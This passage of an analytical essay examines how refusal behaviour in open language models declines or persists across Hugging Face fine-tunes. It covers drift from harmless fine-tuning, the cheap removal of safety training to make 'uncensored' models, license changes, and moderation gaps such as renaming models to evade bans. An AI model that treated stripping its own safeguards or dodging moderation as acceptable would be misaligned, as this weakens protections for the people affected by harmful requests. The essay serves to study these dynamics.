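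The changes inside the models don't suggest that ordinary training targets refusal. Researchers can estimate a direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusal. In the two smaller families, Han and Takahashi found that fine-tuning moved the parameters along this direction no more than random changes would have.

But changes that don't target refusal can still tend to reduce it. Most random adjustments to an accurate watch make it less accurate, because far more settings are wrong than right. If the official model's refusals depend on a similarly delicate arrangement, training for other purposes will usually disturb them. A model that already refuses little has less refusal to lose, which fits the laboratory results of Hsiung and colleagues.

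A better test would compare randomly chosen fine-tunes with the exact model each one started from, running both without instructions to refuse. People would also need to check the judges' verdicts. About 200 independent pairs would usually be enough to tell a 60–40 split from an even one. The sample should include fine-tunes made with many different datasets and training tools.

### Do other traits change in one direction?

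Laufer and colleagues studied many more models, but they examined metadata rather than refusal. They converted each model's metadata into a list of terms, gave more weight to unusual terms, and measured how much the lists overlapped. They then compared related models in trees of fine-tunes, leaving out merges, adapters and quantized copies.

Suppose Heron's page has 20 tags, and two people each fine-tune the model and change three tags at random. Each derivative then differs from Heron by three tags, but the two derivatives usually differ from each other by about six. Random changes should therefore make siblings resemble each other less than they resemble their parent, but Laufer and colleagues found that siblings resemble each other more.

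Software could cause much of this resemblance. About 30% of derivative models have cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". If a popular training program adds the same tags to every model, siblings will look alike even if their makers had nothing else in common. Siblings could also come to refuse similarly if many people fine-tune models on the same data, but similar metadata doesn't show that they do.

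The most detailed results concern licenses. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between a model and its derivative and found that the license changed in 15% of them. They then arranged the 20 most common licenses in the order that best fit the changes, and 84% of changes followed that order. If the changes had no consistent direction, even the best order would fit only slightly more than half of them.

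Licenses generally change from restrictive and commercial ones to permissive ones and to "copyleft" ones, which require derivatives to stay open. For example, people often replace Google's Gemma license with the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT license, even though the Gemma license requires them to pass on its terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers care more about openness than about the risk of legal trouble.

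This is strong evidence of biased modification in licenses, but little evidence of it in refusal, because anyone can change a license by editing a line of text, while refusal depends on the model's parameters. The two could be connected, since the Gemma license prohibits sexually explicit uses and someone who removes it may also want a model with fewer restrictions. A researcher could check by comparing the refusal rates of derivatives that kept the license with those of derivatives that dropped it.

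Documentation also gets shorter along a lineage, with a derivative's model card on average about half as long as its parent's. This doesn't affect refusal, but it gives later users less information about what has changed, so they may be less likely to notice that a model has lost its refusals.

### Do the losses add up over generations?

Small losses in each generation could add up over a long lineage. If Heron refuses 90% of harmful requests and each generation of fine-tuning lowers that by 10 points, its descendants four generations later will refuse only 50%. But most published fine-tunes have fewer than four ancestors.

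Among the fine-tunes for which Laufer and colleagues recorded a parent, only 21% also had a known grandparent, and 10,965 (6%) had a known great-grandparent. A few lineages reach nearly 40 generations when merges and other derivatives are included.

Suppose each round of fine-tuning removes exactly 3 points, close to the median for the ordinary fine-tunes in Han and Takahashi's sample. Counting up to three generations, the average fine-tune has gone through about 1.3 rounds and lost 3.8 points. Most of that loss comes from the first time someone fine-tunes a popular model, and later generations add less than a point to the average.

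These percentages could be too low because some uploaders don't declare a parent. But a company may list its official chat model as a fine-tune of its own base model. That step adds refusals, so it would be wrong to count it as another chance to lose them.

Each fine-tune may also reduce refusal by less as the refusal rate falls. The results of Hsiung and colleagues suggest that harmless fine-tuning pulls models' refusal rates toward an intermediate level. If that level were 50% and each fine-tune moved Heron's lineage halfway there, its refusal rate would fall from 90% to 70%, then 60%, then 55%. This is a guess about repeated fine-tuning, because the researchers fine-tuned each model only once.

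Merges can complicate this pattern because they may combine a model that has lost its refusals with one that has kept them. Compression seems to matter less, at least for models that already refuse little.

### Which explanation do the results support?

The laboratory results support biased modification for models that start with substantial safety training. Han and Takahashi's results on general harmful requests weakly support it too, while their results on computer misuse look more like changes without a preferred direction. The license data supports biased modification only for licenses.

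These results aren't evidence of selection against refusal, because none of the researchers tested whether models that refuse less get more copies. However, when modification is biased, selection for another trait can lower refusal further. Suppose Heron has ten derivatives. Five are for coding and have refusal rates 10 points below Heron's, while the other five are for fiction and refuse as often as Heron. The average refusal rate of the ten is 5 points below Heron's.

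Now suppose people make three exact copies of each coding model and one of each fiction model because more people need help with code. The copies' average refusal rate is 7.5 points below Heron's. In the Price equation, fine-tuning accounts for 5 points of the decline and copying for the other 2.5, even though nobody chose a model for how often it refused.

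## What works in favor of models that keep refusing?

Refusal probably survives on model hubs mainly because AI companies keep publishing new models that refuse harmful requests, and people who make derivatives keep switching to them. Many organizations also prefer official models, and hubs can remove models or make them harder to find. But there is little evidence that people copy a model because it refuses harmful requests, so these factors seem to limit how far the loss of refusal spreads more than they select for refusal.

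### New releases restart lineages

Suppose Heron's descendants refuse half as often as Heron did by the time its developer publishes Heron 2, which is better at nearly everything. A hobbyist who wants to make a new fiction model will probably build on Heron 2 instead of one of those descendants. Her model starts from Heron 2's refusal rate, so it doesn't inherit the earlier drop in refusals.

To see how much this matters, suppose official models always refuse 90% of harmful requests and each round of modification lowers that by 5 points. In each generation, half the derivatives come straight from the latest official model and half from the previous generation's derivatives. The first generation refuses 85% of the requests, the second averages 82.5%, the third averages 81.3%, and the average eventually settles at 80%. In general, it settles at

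average refusal rate = R − d/r

where R is the refusal rate of official models, d is the number of points lost per round, and r is the share of derivatives that people make straight from the latest official model. If r is only a tenth, the average eventually falls to 40%. On Hugging Face, most published fine-tunes come directly from the first model in their lineage, which suggests that r is high.

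People who remove refusals provide some of the best evidence that makers switch to new parent models. Chinese base models' share of new uncensored repositories rose from 1% to 55% in little more than a year, and 10a Labs reports that it has since varied between 43% and 51%. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found a similar change among model families. Qwen's share of uncensored repositories rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterward, and that of Google's Gemma rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. Such large changes would be unlikely if everyone had kept building on old model families.

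Some of the change may come from new producers, since not every established producer favors Chinese models. Huihui-ai used Chinese models for 61% of its originals, but MuXodious used Western models for 83%. Whatever the cause, new lineages replaced old ones as the main source of derivatives.

Heron 2 has no parent on the hub, so its arrival isn't selection. But if people then build more on Heron 2 than on Heron's low-refusal descendants, the copying term in the Price equation is positive. They choose Heron 2 for its abilities, and its refusals spread along with those abilities, which is called hitchhiking.

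Hitchhiking can also lower refusal if the most popular new parent model was not trained to refuse, as with Mistral-7B-v0.1. Replacement protects refusal only as long as the most attractive new models refuse harmful requests, and a handful of companies determine whether they do.

### Refusal removal restarts too

Each official release also gives people a new model to remove refusals from. According to Sokhansanj, the number of uncensored models grew faster after Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and again after Mistral's releases that autumn. Growth slowed in 2025, which Sokhansanj links to a shortage of notable new base models.

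The evidence for these bursts is fairly loose. Sokhansanj compared release dates with a graph of monthly counts and placed Qwen2 in mid-2023, a year before its actual release. The slowdown also didn't last, as an automated tool caused production to surge from November 2025. Still, it makes sense that producers wait for new models, since an uncensored version of an outdated model attracts few people.

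Removing refusals from each new release is cheap. Sokhansanj cites a team that used 2024 technology to strip most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. A new official model may therefore be the only version available for just a short time, until someone publishes a copy without its refusals.

The average refusal rate can mislead someone worried about harmful requests, because the best refusal-removed model gets better with each official release even if the average derivative refuses as much as before. Suppose refusal-removed models make up 5% of Heron's derivatives and later 5% of Heron 2's. The share hasn't changed, but the new models can help with requests that the old ones were too weak to answer well.

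### The cost of removing refusals

Removing refusals generally does little or no harm to a model's ability on ordinary tasks, so ability gives users little reason to prefer the original. Suppose Heron solves 70% of a programmer's coding problems and Heron-Free solves 69%. She would have to test each model on more than 30,000 problems for a statistical test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A benchmark might rank Heron slightly higher, which would help it attract users, but they would be choosing it for its coding ability.

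A company could make refusals harder to remove. Sokhansanj suspects that they are already harder to remove from Microsoft's Phi models, whose share of uncensored repositories fell from 3.5% to 1.4% after March 2025 even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. The models' specialized training in reasoning may be the reason. But the share would also have fallen if hobbyists had become more interested in Qwen and Gemma, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

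Casper and colleagues expect that further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They think developers can at most make this too much trouble for most people. That could stop many hobbyists from removing refusals themselves, but they could still download a version someone else had made. If removing Heron's refusals cost $50,000 instead of $200, one determined person or company could still pay once and publish the result. Companies sometimes pay for such work, as Venice.ai did when it commissioned a model from the creator of Dolphin.

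Making refusals harder to remove would still delay the first version without them and reduce the number of competing versions. If the delay lasted until most users had moved on to the next official model, it could considerably limit the spread of these versions.

### Official models as the default choice

Official models that refuse often can still be very popular. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored only 4.8 on RefusalBench, where models earn most of their points by not refusing. At 3 million downloads a month, gpt-oss-120b would take a little over 14 months to match the 43.1 million that Sokhansanj counted for all uncensored models.

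Businesses probably account for part of this popularity. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* reports that over 200,000 companies use the site to find, assess, modify and deploy models. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website will get the blame if the chatbot helps a customer write a scam. Its managers can more easily defend choosing a well-known company's model than an anonymous hobbyist's, even if the two perform equally well.

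Derivatives can also create legal problems. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 98 open models behind the 52 web services it studied and found that the services violated the licenses of at least a quarter of these models. A company's lawyers can read an official model's license on its page, but for a distant derivative they may have to check whether every developer in the chain passed on the original terms, because some replace licenses without permission.

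These are good reasons to choose an official model, but a company that chooses one may not get a model that refuses. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* looked for safety-trained models among the releases of established organizations, because organizations like these are more likely than individuals to vet a model carefully. But it also classified three of Mistral's official models as uncensored. Together, these three had 42.5 million downloads, nearly as many as all the models in Sokhansanj's dataset combined.

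A company can also add its own filter for harmful questions and answers, and then it may not care much whether the model refuses. It may even prefer an official model that refuses less, because mistaken refusals annoy its customers. Some businesses sell low refusal as a feature. 10a Labs reports that Venice.ai offers 144 models, including uncensored ones and mainstream ones such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

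Business demand probably affects downloads more than it affects the number of published derivatives. If the bank fine-tunes Heron on its customer service records, it will probably keep the result private, because the records are confidential. The download still adds to Heron's total, but no new model that refuses is published on the hub.

To tell whether businesses select for refusal, we would need to know how they choose between official models. Suppose two models have similar abilities, prices and licenses, but one refuses 95% of harmful requests and the other 60%. If companies consistently chose the first, or wrote minimum refusal rates into their contracts, they would be selecting for refusal. If they chose the model from the more famous developer, they would favor refusal only when famous developers trained their models to refuse.

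### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's content policy restricts several kinds of harmful content, including content that tries to generate malicious code or gain unauthorized access to systems. The clauses published by ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' policies, don't prohibit a low refusal rate itself. The restrictions could apply to a model that its maker advertises for writing malware. They apply less clearly to Heron-Free, which would help with malware if asked but which most people might use for fiction.

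Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) calls consent a core value, and applies it both to what users see and to how the site's content represents people. This gives Hugging Face clear grounds to act against a model that makes sexual images of a real person, but a text model that answers every question doesn't violate anyone's consent in the same way.

Hugging Face also relies heavily on users to report problems, and its *Moderation* explains that reporting a model opens a public discussion on the site. But someone who downloads Heron-Free because it doesn't refuse has no reason to report it, and people who would object to it may never visit its page.

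*Consiglieres in the Shadow* found a "Not For All Audiences" tag on 1,916 of its 11,598 uncensored models (16.5%), and treats these as models that Hugging Face had flagged for violating its policy. But Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* says that anyone can propose the tag and a model's authors decide whether to accept it. The tag is meant to warn visitors about violent and sexual content, and they can click past the message that appears when they open the page.

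The 16.5% is therefore a poor measure of how often Hugging Face acts against uncensored models. It also misses many sexual models. The same study found 3,446 models for sexual role-play, so at least 1,530 of those lacked the tag.

Hugging Face can delete a model, suspend an account, or ask the owner to restrict access. It can also make a model less visible in the trending list and in users' feeds, and ConductAtlas quotes "Unranking the Content" as one of the policy's enforcement measures. Reducing visibility could greatly affect which models people choose, because they can't choose a model they never hear about. It might also provoke less resistance than deletion, since the files would stay available to anyone who already knew where to find them.

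### What happens when models disappear?

The Hugging Face account Triangle104 and its 936 compressed copies of uncensored models, about 11% of all the copies in 10a Labs' study, disappeared after 10a Labs had collected the data for its study. 10a Labs doesn't say why the account disappeared. Hugging Face may have removed it, or its owner may have deleted it.

People could still get many of the same models from other accounts, which had published the originals and often other copies. For example, Triangle104, mradermacher and bartowski had all repackaged the model that Venice.ai commissioned. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* also found 33% of the uncensored models it studied on at least one of five platforms other than Hugging Face, though this includes never-aligned models such as Mistral's, which other sites have ordinary reasons to offer.

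Removing the largest redistributors would have a bigger immediate effect. Apart from Triangle104, the two largest were mradermacher and RichardErkhov, which together supplied about 40% of the compressed copies in the study. Hugging Face could remove those copies by closing both accounts. Other people could compress the originals again, but users would have to wait, and some obscure models might never be compressed again.

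A clearer example of people restoring removed models comes from Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, it banned models designed to generate images of real people. Many people had used these models to make sexual images without the subjects' consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users began archiving the models before the ban and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face. The copies had generic names, and people used a separate website to identify them.

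Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 such models. 404 Media found over 5,000 of them, roughly a tenth, on Hugging Face. More may have survived in places that nobody checked. The ban still made these models harder to find. People could no longer come across them on Civitai or find them on Hugging Face by searching for a person's name, though anyone who knew about the archive could still get them.

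Hugging Face was also slow to act, although its policy forbids sexual content made without consent. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Transformer's journalists sent the company a list of models in July 2025. Hugging Face removed some but left others online, and it did not ban the accounts that had uploaded the most. If it enforces a clear rule this unevenly, we shouldn't expect it to do much about refusal removal, which its rules don't clearly forbid.

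The Civitai case is an imperfect guide to what would happen if Hugging Face banned refusal-removed language models. People leaving Civitai could move to a larger site that hosted their files for free, but those leaving Hugging Face would have no equally large alternative. Sokhansanj notes that other hubs have far fewer users and that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope. Many of the Civitai models were also small adapters, whereas a full language model can take up many gigabytes.

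Uploaders who wanted to avoid such a ban would probably use generic names, as the Civitai archivists did. They would lose many downloads, because people find refusal-removed models by searching for words such as "uncensored". If its maker named Heron-Free "test-model-7", moderators might not notice it, but most potential users wouldn't find it either.

However, a ban enforced by searching for names would select against the "uncensored" label, not low refusal itself. Heron-Story would stay up because nobody had described it as uncensored. Researchers who count uncensored models by keyword would find far fewer, even if many of the same models remained on the site under other names.

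### Has anything changed since Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face?

Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in September 2026, but Hugging Face's content policy doesn't seem to have changed. The current version dates from April 10, 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change by October 21, 2026, seven weeks after the announcement. That doesn't rule out stricter enforcement, since the policy already allows Hugging Face to moderate additional kinds of content as AI develops.

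Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* describes one removal since then. In October 2026, the security publication Hive Security reported that Hugging Face had taken down a modified version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 for violating its content policy. Hive Security found no evidence that Nvidia was involved. The policy covers topics from malware to privacy, so this case doesn't show that removing a model's refusals now violates it.

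Fear of such removals can lead people to make more copies. After the Nvidia deal, some bloggers urged people to download their favorite open models, including compressed versions, while they still could. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, replied that the site wasn't going anywhere. But later moderation can't remove copies that people have already saved.

Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open to models from all developers. It also says its resources can improve safety and model evaluation there (Lilly, 2026, *It's Official*). Better evaluation could favor models that refuse if Hugging Face displayed each model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. A bank could then choose a model that declines to write scams but still answers ordinary questions about loans. People who want a model that never refuses could use the same figures to find one, so whether refusing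 models were copied more would depend on which group downloads and builds on more models.
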